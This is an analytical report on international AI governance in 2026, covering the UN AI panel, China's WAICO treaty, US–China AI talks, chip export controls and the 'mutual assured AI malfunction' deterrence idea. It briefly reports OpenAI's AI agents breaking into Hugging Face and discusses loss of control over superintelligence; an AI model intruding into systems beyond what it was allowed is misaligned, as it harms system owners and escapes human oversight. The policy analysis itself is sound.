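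If China stayed out, the body would have to compete for members. McFaul, in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, expects developing countries to ignore American warnings if Chinese companies sell cheaper AI models and the United States offers no alternative. A country that failed one bloc's standards could then buy from the other. The FATF has never faced a rival backed by a currency as useful as the dollar, and the Montreal Protocol never competed with a treaty that let its members keep making the banned chemicals.

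## The UN's AI bodies and China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Governments have already founded several international AI bodies, none of which can inspect a company or punish a government. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual conference, and China created an organization with its own treaty. The United States, whose companies control most of the world's AI compute, voted against the panel's membership and has not joined the Chinese organization.

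### The UN's panel and dialogue

The General Assembly promised both UN bodies in September 2024 and set their terms in resolution 79/325, adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals, not as government representatives. No more than two can come from the same country. Each year they write a report summarizing existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, excluding military AI. Much like the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, it can be relevant to policy but must not prescribe it.

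UN Secretary-General António Guterres chose the 40 from more than 2,600 candidates. They include two Americans, two Chinese, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners compare approaches. The first one took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, and the panel released a preliminary report there. According to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026), the report presented evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. At the meeting, Guterres announced a child safety pledge, a global fund for AI, a training network and a scheme for disclosing AI's environmental costs. These initiatives concern how people use AI and who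 benefits from it more than how capable developers should make it.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the same month. The panel called the incident "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people could lose control of AI, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports. The statement carries some weight because no company or government employs the panel. But the panel has no right to see a company's records. It knew about the break-in because OpenAI and others had disclosed it.

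The UN Security Council is the only UN body that could impose binding rules on every country, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". That same month OpenAI was calling for an American-led coalition on standards, so Altman may not have wanted the UN to make those decisions either.

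### Why the United States rejects global governance of AI

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control of AI. He repeated the point in New Delhi in February 2026.

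The same month, the General Assembly approved Guterres's list of panel members by 117 votes to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. America's European and Asian allies voted in favour, as did Russia and China. An American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate.

One of the two main reasons the officials give is sovereignty. Kratsios argued that a good future with AI depends on independent nations, not on international bureaucracy. This is a weak objection to a panel that can only write reports, because by Morgenthau's test a country loses no sovereignty by letting the panel publish its findings. The objection would be strong against the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues if the United States had no veto under it.

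The other reason is competition. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 complained that the UN and other bodies had promoted burdensome regulation, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for surveillance technology. This reason deserves more weight, because if a UN report persuades Brazil or Indonesia to adopt a rule, American companies have to follow it there, even if Congress never considers it.

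The United States still cooperates with other countries on some AI issues, and seems to object mostly to bodies in which it has one vote among 193 and no veto. It belongs to the network of national institutes that test AI models, and in September 2025 President Trump proposed an AI system to help verify the ban on biological weapons. It has also built its own coalition on chip supplies, Pax Silica.

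The incidents of summer 2026 did not obviously change this. In September, 22 leaders signed a call for stronger control of frontier AI, but neither the United States nor China joined them. Unpaid dues are another sign of weak support. The United States is responsible for the largest share of the UN's regular budget, but in early 2026 it owed more than $2 billion. In January it also announced that it would leave the climate panel on which the AI panel is modelled.

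### What China founded in Shanghai

Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Three days earlier, the White House had published its plan for winning the AI race. According to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*, Beijing presented the new body as one that would supplement the UN and let each member develop AI in its own way.

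A year later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Guterres attended. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of a governance initiative that President Xi Jinping launched in 2023, and saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table". So although WAICO is independent of the UN, UN officials have not treated it as a hostile rival.

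More countries soon followed. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 signatories. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 of them:

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed later |
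|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia, Myanmar, Uzbekistan, Malaysia, Kazakhstan, Cambodia, Tajikistan, Laos, Kyrgyzstan, Oman | Vietnam, Iran, Brunei |
| Africa | Ethiopia, South Africa, Kenya, Algeria, Mozambique, Cameroon, Zambia, Senegal, Congo (Brazzaville), Lesotho | Tanzania, Sudan, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Venezuela, Cuba, Nicaragua | Dominica |
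| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The list includes no member of the European Union, nor does it include Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea or Australia. India, which belongs with China to the BRICS group of large developing countries, is also missing. Thailand is not on the list either, although its prime minister spoke at the launch conference. None of the chip industry's main foreign suppliers signed, so WAICO could not threaten to cut off anyone's supply of lithography machines or advanced memory.

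### What the WAICO agreement says

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the WAICO agreement article by article. The agreement covers only civilian AI. WAICO is to match countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it, train people, encourage open-source development, and help members align their strategies, rules and technical standards. Magliveras describes no inspectors, no limits on training AI systems, and no penalty for a member that ignores a decision. SESEC reports that the agreement also commits WAICO to respect national sovereignty.

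A Council of all the members makes the decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum. It tries to reach consensus, and if that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 29 members, the quorum would be 20, and 14 votes would be enough (Magliveras says 13, which is just under two-thirds). With 38 members, those numbers would be 26 and 18. China has no veto under these rules, so other members could in theory outvote it. But WAICO has its headquarters in Shanghai and depends on China for most of the technology it can offer, so few members would gain by defying China.

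WAICO can get money from members' annual contributions, from project revenue and, if the Council approves, from companies, individuals and other governments. Members can leave after giving at least a year's notice.

Magliveras suggests that the Council might produce legally binding principles for AI without a new treaty. That seems optimistic, because members signed up for help with AI, and binding rules would be harder for them to accept. At the launch, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and promised a Chinese weather-warning system to 30 nations, according to Caixin Global. Countries such as Zambia and Laos can benefit from this while changing almost nothing about their own conduct. In the terms of Downs and colleagues, the agreement is shallow, so its wide membership is little guide to whether it could restrain anyone.

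The agreement, which needs three ratifications to take effect, also may not be in force yet. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified it on 6 November 2026, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) says this was the first approval by any of the 38. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November, according to the Russian news service Vesti, which makes two. The Russian business site Klerk.ru says the agreement took effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two.

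If WAICO does start with three members, two would make a quorum and both would have to agree, so Magliveras's arithmetic is wrong here too when he worries that a single vote could carry a decision. His broader concern is fair, because two or three governments could end up running an organization that hopes to represent much of the world while the others wait for their parliaments' approval.

At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics and asked for affordable access to chips and models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Its delegate also criticized American and Israeli military uses of AI, although WAICO's agreement excludes military matters. This suggests that members may use WAICO to put shared complaints about American technology policy on record.

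In November, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO, as UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* reports. The agreement requires so little that the United States could join without giving up much. But it would be helping to build an organization in its main rival's largest city, and American officials have refused to accept even a UN panel.

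### Proposals still open

The September call came from the president of Finland, Alexander Stubb, and the prime minister of Norway, Jonas Gahr Støre. The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore were among those who signed it. They want developers to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to check the results. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, help with verification and convene governments when AI reaches agreed levels of capability. The leaders asked only for exploration, but such an institution would do more than the UN's existing bodies can. Their countries are rich, and several matter to the chip supply.

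Five days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. A framework convention sets out general duties first and leaves the demanding parts for later agreements, as governments did with the ozone layer in 1985. Balakrishnan pointed to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, as a model for technical standards and to the IAEA as a model for verification. He said the main obstacle is that countries don't trust one another, so he would begin with common testing methods and the reporting of incidents across borders. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration asking the General Assembly to start negotiations.

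Biometric Update notes that the proposal leaves open whether an international body would have any enforcement powers of its own and whether one country would accept another's evaluation of a model. The second question may matter sooner, because if countries don't accept each other's evaluations, developers would have to repeat the same tests in every market.

Britain plans to use a different forum, the G20. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office, Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 G20 presidency, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which is an advantage over the September call, but it works by consensus, so either country can weaken or block the text.

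The General Assembly will hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December, and the next Global Dialogue is due in May 2027. By then the UN should have a new secretary-general. The United States can veto candidates in the Security Council, so it has some influence over how hard the new secretary-general pushes for AI governance.

### Whether to build an agency now

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, were both involved in the UN advisory body whose work led to the panel and the Dialogue. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) treat the panel and the Dialogue as a beginning and propose an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. The agency would keep a global base of evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments regulate, and give them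 a trusted place to share information about frontier risks, but it would not license every model.

They argue that AI is advancing faster than governments can legislate, and that each government regulates in its own way even though AI companies and the harms from AI cross borders. They expect most countries to end up adopting rules that others wrote. They also argue that companies ask for trust but resist outside scrutiny, and that without deliberate effort, a few countries will capture most of the benefits.

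They accept that the United States and China are indispensable in the long run, but the boldest part of their plan is for other countries to start without waiting for them. A coalition including Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the Gulf states could begin the work and build legitimacy over time.

Chesterman and Hall also say that the problem is mainly between governments and private companies, and only secondarily between East and West. That is true for most governments, but most of the companies are American, and the US government has direct authority over them. It used that authority in June 2026, when it issued an order that led Anthropic to take its best model offline. A coalition of middle powers could have protested, but could not have issued or reversed such an order.

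Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) argue in *Global AI governance* that a new central agency is the wrong goal. They say it would have to overcome two kinds of obstacle. The first is rivalry, which makes governments unwilling to trust one another, especially over a technology that could bring military and economic advantage. The second is the poor state of international institutions, which have more members than before, overlapping mandates and rules that are hard to change. The agency would also need wide powers, including access to private companies' work, and its mandate might be out of date before it had learned how to use those powers.

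Roberts and colleagues would rather strengthen what they call the regime complex, the loose collection of bodies that already deal with AI. These include the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), the G7, UNESCO and the organizations that write technical standards. If talks stall in one, work can continue in another. They want these bodies to share information, agree who does what and work towards common goals, guided by an expert body. They suggest that the OECD do the expert work for now, perhaps with a mandate from the G20 to make it more acceptable outside Europe.

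Roberts and colleagues use climate policy as their precedent. Governments spent decades trying to negotiate a central agreement and failed badly at Copenhagen in 2009. After that they relied more on countries, cities and companies making their own commitments. Roberts and colleagues see this as progress, and in some ways it was. But participants who choose their own commitments tend to choose ones they were willing to make anyway, and global emissions kept rising for years.

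The paper describes the existing bodies as weak. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but by 2023 fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to put it into practice. Vague principles also hide disagreement. Every G20 member supports fairness in AI, but the EU restricts facial recognition on fairness grounds, while China has permitted systems that recognize people's ethnicity. Where several bodies write competing standards, a company can choose whichever suits it.

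Events since 2024 have supported parts of their argument and undercut others. They thought there was only a slim chance of founding several new institutions through a strong democratic procedure, but the General Assembly founded two the following year. Both are weak, though, and WAICO has added to the fragmentation they warned about. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which they considered more promising because it would be binding, had no ratifications by August 2026, according to Magliveras.

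Technical work has gone better. In July 2026 the ITU launched a group on identity and trust for AI agents, backed by 54 governments. The ITU group that writes security standards increased its projects on agents from eight to 25 in a year. Of the 42 national delegations at its June meeting, 29 came from countries that borrow from the World Bank, so participation was not limited to rich countries. A standard can describe how to identify an agent, keep records of what it did and suspend it, but someone other than the ITU has to make companies use the standard.

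The two positions are closer than they look. Chesterman and Hall's agency would do many of the jobs that Roberts and colleagues want done, and would build on the existing network of testing institutes. For those jobs, whether the staff work for a new agency or an old one is probably secondary. The choice would matter much more if the agency were meant to grow into an inspectorate, since the OECD and UNESCO are unlikely to take on that role.

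### What these bodies can do without the leading power

Gathering evidence depends least on the US government's cooperation. The panel has American members although their government voted against it, and much of the research it reads is American. But a few companies hold the most important evidence about frontier AI. The panel can ask them for it, and governments with large markets could require companies to share some of it as a condition of sale. It would still be hard to get evidence about models that companies use only in their own laboratories.

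Norms can also spread without the strongest state, as the treaty banning anti-personnel mines did, and can even embarrass a great power, as the League's questions about the mandates sometimes did. But a norm against letting AI systems improve themselves without supervision would have to change the behaviour of a handful of American and Chinese developers, and compliance by a hundred countries with no such developers would make no difference.

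WAICO is better placed to act as a bloc. Its 38 signatories make up about a fifth of the UN's members. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that 37 of them cover nearly half the world's population and territory, though their share of the population is closer to two-fifths. If these countries adopt the same technical standards, companies that want to sell to them will have a reason to follow those standards too. SESEC asks whether this would amount to adopting Chinese standards, which seems likely where Chinese companies supply the equipment and train the staff. That would strengthen China's position in its competition with the United States without slowing either country down.

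The best argument for starting early is that a weak body can become a stronger one. Roberts and colleagues note that the IAEA gained substantial powers only after governments concluded the NPT in 1968. They mean this as a warning about how hard such institutions are to build, but it also supports Chesterman and Hall's argument, because governments in 1968 already had an inspectorate to build on. If a disaster changed minds in Washington and Beijing, it would help to have trained staff, tested evaluation methods and a draft convention ready.

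But both superpowers were members of the IAEA from the beginning, funded it and shaped its rules. An agency that middle powers designed among themselves might not suit the two governments they hoped would join later. The United States never joined the League of Nations, even though the League's rules largely followed President Wilson's design.

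## Direct US–China agreements and deterrence without an agency

Most realists would expect the United States and China to bargain directly over the few things both want and otherwise rely on threats, rather than put AI under an agency. In 2026 Trump and Xi met three times, and AI came up at each summit.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI risks in May 2024. Later that year the two governments agreed that people should keep control over nuclear weapons. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes the following two years as a freeze, which ended when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and the presidents agreed to start a new dialogue.

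Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to create a communication channel for SI incidents. SI is Trump's preferred name for AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports the same two commitments but calls the technology AI, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as saying only that it "respects" the American wording.

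The quoted passage has no definition of an incident, no names of the officials who would answer, and no date for opening the channel. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count as one. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche worries about a case like the OpenAI break-ins in which AI agents get into sensitive Chinese or American systems. Neither government has a clear way to assure the other that it did not order such an attack.

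Researchers had already suggested how to fill these gaps. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* argues that the existing hotlines fall short on speed, technical expertise, agreed procedures and resilience. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing body in which officials, companies and cybersecurity experts would also review incidents afterwards.

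Keeping this promise mostly means answering the telephone, so there is little to verify. But a government may not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government would also have good reason not to report an embarrassing incident, and the other government would then have to discover it through its own intelligence.

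### Human involvement in military decisions

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that AI must always remain under human control but does not mention military decisions.

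Bessent also described the agreement in two ways. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Many warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. If AI controlled such a gun, the broader wording would forbid it from firing without human involvement, but the narrower wording would not.

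We also don't know how much a person would have to do before approving a target. An officer might study each target for an hour, or approve a hundred in a minute because the computer recommended them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so it can decide faster than its enemies. He thinks that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

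TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Outside inspectors would find compliance very hard to check, because the relevant evidence is inside military command systems. Even after an attack, a government could say that an officer had approved it.

The agreement may still have some value, because an American or Chinese officer who objects to an automated system can now cite the president's own promise. But generals rarely want to give up command, so both countries might have kept people involved anyway. The promise would become harder to keep in a war, when the side that waited for human approval might lose ships to one that did not.

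Trump announced something broader on 20 November, saying that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) gives no details of what the guardrails would contain, how they would apply or when negotiations would start. The announcement was still a change for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China win. Bessent said on the same day that the military agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

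### Chip controls in the week of the summit

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting American AI chips in other countries. It took effect on the day Trump met Xi, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, according to the announcement by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent was therefore responsible both for pressure on China and for presenting the new agreement with it.

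Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit is about 750 H100s. At the per-chip speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 750 H100s would take about sixteen days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the point at which their proposed treaty would prohibit training, and more than four years to reach 10²⁶. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough computing power to train a modest model, but not one at the frontier.

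The rule can also apply to chips already in use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre needs American permission if it later starts renting too much computing power to a Chinese company. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil had signed China's WAICO agreement that summer, but the agreement does not protect them from this kind of pressure.

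These controls do not yet pressure China to keep an agreement on AI safety. For that, Washington would have to relax them when China complied and tighten them when it cheated.

Experts disagree about whether to try this. Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue* reports that Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider loosening controls in exchange for a safety pact, while the consultant Paul Triolo fears that harsher controls would make technical talks harder. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends keeping export controls out of the talks. The November summit is some evidence against Triolo's view, because Xi still discussed AI safety despite the new rule. But the presidents agreed only to things that required little of them, so the rule may yet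 prevent a more demanding agreement.

Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it could buy with a licence, because it was trying to develop its own. He thought Chinese chipmakers were many years behind. If they catch up, an American offer to relax export controls will be worth less.

China can also put pressure on the United States. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures that week, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to America, and the suspension was due to expire later in November. American manufacturers need these minerals to make chips and other products.

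### Mutual assured AI malfunction

If the two governments can't agree to limit AI, they might still deter each other from going too far. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, set out this idea in their 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy". They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

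Suppose China learns that an American company is about to build a superintelligence. If the company can control it, the United States may dominate China permanently. If the company loses control, China may suffer along with everyone else. Either way, China has a reason to stop the project, perhaps by corrupting the training run, hacking the data centre or, as a last resort, bombing it. The United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese project. If each government expects the other to respond this way, neither should start such a project.

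*Against racing to AGI* points out an advantage of such a system. Each country tries to slow the other, as in a race, but both end up slowing down. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that threats of sabotage may even be the default, because governments could arrive at them without negotiating. But several conditions must hold for MAIM to be stable.

To deter each other, the two governments have to know what the other is building. Satellites can find a very large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that *Superintelligence Strategy* underestimates this difficulty. A government that missed a project would fail to deter it, and one that wrongly believed it had found a project might attack, as the United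 States did when it invaded Iraq over a nuclear programme that no longer existed.

**Agreeing on a threshold.** AI research can become more automated a little at a time, without any event as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion, so a government might tolerate each small step until it was too late to respond. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would allow sabotage like MAIM's but ties it to a published training limit. Under MAIM, the two governments could set a limit or leave each other guessing. Guessing might make both more cautious, but one could also cross a line it did not know about.

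**Making the threat believable.** Sabotage has hurt weapons programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear work and cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes. But Iran replaced its damaged centrifuges, and North Korea still built a bomb. None of these countries could have retaliated with a large nuclear strike, as the United States or China could.

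Cyberattacks are also problematic as deterrents because a government has to convince its rival that the attack would work, and demonstrating a weakness helps the rival fix it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that frontier projects could become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, and that deterrence would then rest on threats of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable.

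An attack on a data centre might look like the start of a wider war, especially if it also cut off services that hospitals or banks used. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* lists three remedies: clear rules for escalation, openness about AI infrastructure, and building data centres far from cities. Distance from cities would reduce deaths, but a missile strike on a data centre in the Nevada desert would still be an attack on the United States.

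The critics also include Peter Wildeford, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to such critics by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja think capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could make those threats more stable.

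History supports Hendrycks and Khoja less than one might expect. The United States let the Soviet Union get the bomb, and in the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme but decided against it. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that a country with its own nuclear weapons can live with a nuclear rival, because it can retaliate, but might have no defence against a superintelligence. That is a good reason to think governments would feel more pressure to attack, but it doesn't show that they would recognize the danger in time or risk nuclear war on uncertain intelligence.

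The proposed remedies also bring back much of what MAIM seemed to avoid. To see inside each other's data centres and agree on what is forbidden, the two countries would need something like inspectors and a treaty. MAIM might give both countries a reason to sign such a treaty, but threats alone would not solve its hardest problems.

### How a decisive lead changes the bargain

A government that expects to win has less reason to accept limits. A simple example, with invented numbers, shows how much less. Suppose that winning the AI race is worth 100 and losing it is worth 0. If people lose control of the AI, both countries get 0. Let *q* be the leader's chance of winning if control holds, and *c* the chance that a race ends in loss of control. Racing is then worth 100 × *q* × (1 − *c*) to the leader. An agreement that removed the danger and split the benefits evenly would be worth 50, so the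 leader would accept when

*c* ≥ 1 − 0.5/*q*

| Leader's chance of winning | Lowest risk at which the leader accepts an even split |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 75% | 33% |
| 90% | 44% |
| 100% | 50% |

When the race is close, even a tiny risk of losing control is enough, but a leader that felt sure of winning would need to believe the risk was 50%.

An uneven agreement could solve this. If the leader has a 75 per cent chance of winning, it could take 75 of the 100 and leave 25 for its rival, and both would do at least as well as by racing, whatever the risk. This is Mearsheimer's point that agreements have to match the distribution of power. But the two countries may not agree on who is ahead. If the United States puts its chance at 75 per cent and China puts its own at 50, their expected shares add up to 125 before allowing for the risk, but there is only 100 to share. No division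 would then satisfy both unless the risk was at least 20 per cent.

The example also assumes that both countries keep the agreement. In a repeated game, cheating is deterred only if the victim can retaliate in a later round, and a decisive lead might remove that chance. A leader could sign, wait until its rival had fallen too far behind to respond, and then take everything. Knowing this, the weaker country might prefer to sabotage the leader early or refuse any agreement that let the gap grow.

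A comfortable lead can still make talking easier. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more leeway to approve talks, though Chan considered an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Both views can be right, because the US can exchange advice on how to test a model without giving up its lead.

Fear of losing control has the opposite effect, because it raises *c*. Leaders in both countries have expressed some of this fear. Xi said in Shenzhen that AI must stay under human control, and Trump said of superintelligence that "it may be too super". Wang, a MAIM co-author, wrote in a 22 November essay that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, a security institute in Beijing, also see signs that the two countries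 are converging on the importance of AI safety.

This shared fear gives even rivals a reason to help each other with safety. A guest on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) described the AI dialogue as resting on mutual interest rather than mutual trust. But both governments have to share the fear, and it has to outweigh their hope of winning. Bessent treated the danger as a reason to go faster when he called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese AI.

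### Whether small agreements can grow

Leicht, writing before the 2026 summits, thinks it is nearly impossible to build meaningful international institutions before advanced AI arrives. One reason is that the United States needs little from other countries. If Americans wanted to restrict their AI companies, Congress or the states could do it without a treaty. Countries that want a treaty have little to offer in exchange, and serious verification would expose secrets that both leading powers guard closely.

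Leicht's other main reason is that governments keep changing their minds quickly about what AI is, and each change upsets earlier bargains. The EU's AI Act began as technical legislation on a fairly minor subject. When AI became politically important, heads of government took over, reopened what officials had settled and nearly let the law fail. An international negotiation that started out about deepfakes and ended up being about military power would probably go worse.

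He expects agreements to be narrow and to come after a shock, with leaders settling the terms in a hurry. His best example is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which dealt with one danger from one country, although he admits it did not last. He therefore wants researchers to prepare short, separate proposals that tired negotiators could use under time pressure.

The events of 2026 fit much of this. The summits were meetings of leaders, their AI agreements were narrow, and the channel came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But Leicht's title, *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, is harder to defend if taken literally. The channel and the dialogue exist at least on paper, and governments agreed to them before any disaster on the scale he has in mind. He also accepts that temporary treaties have often led to broader institutions.

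The Cold War is the best evidence that rival powers can make direct agreements. Washington and Moscow agreed to install a hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. They signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August, the NPT in 1968 and limits on missiles and missile defences in 1972. They created the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials met regularly and in private, to handle disputes about these limits. In the 1980s the Americans complained there about a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences, and agreed to dismantle it.

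This commission had no inspectors, no power to punish, and no authority above its two members, but it let them pursue a complaint for years without ending the agreement. Realists can point out that the Soviet Union conceded only under a new leader who wanted better relations with the West. They can add that the two countries had roughly equal nuclear forces by 1972, and that the United States left the treaty on missile defences in 2002, when Russia was much weaker.

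Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the beginnings of something similar. He says in the Associated Press's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the September summit's emphasis on working-level talks, military contacts and crisis management suggests an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". The two governments had also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. In Shenzhen they promised an action plan for the whole relationship.

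MacCarthy and Schonander recommend using the AI talks for a modest exchange of technical methods on cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems before any move towards arms control. They want each delegation to include senior officials and experts. Through such an exchange, the two governments could learn to use the same tests and terms, which they would need for any stricter agreement. But American and Chinese officials would first have to decide what counts as an AI incident, whereas the Soviet–American commission had precise limits to discuss, such as where each country could put a radar.
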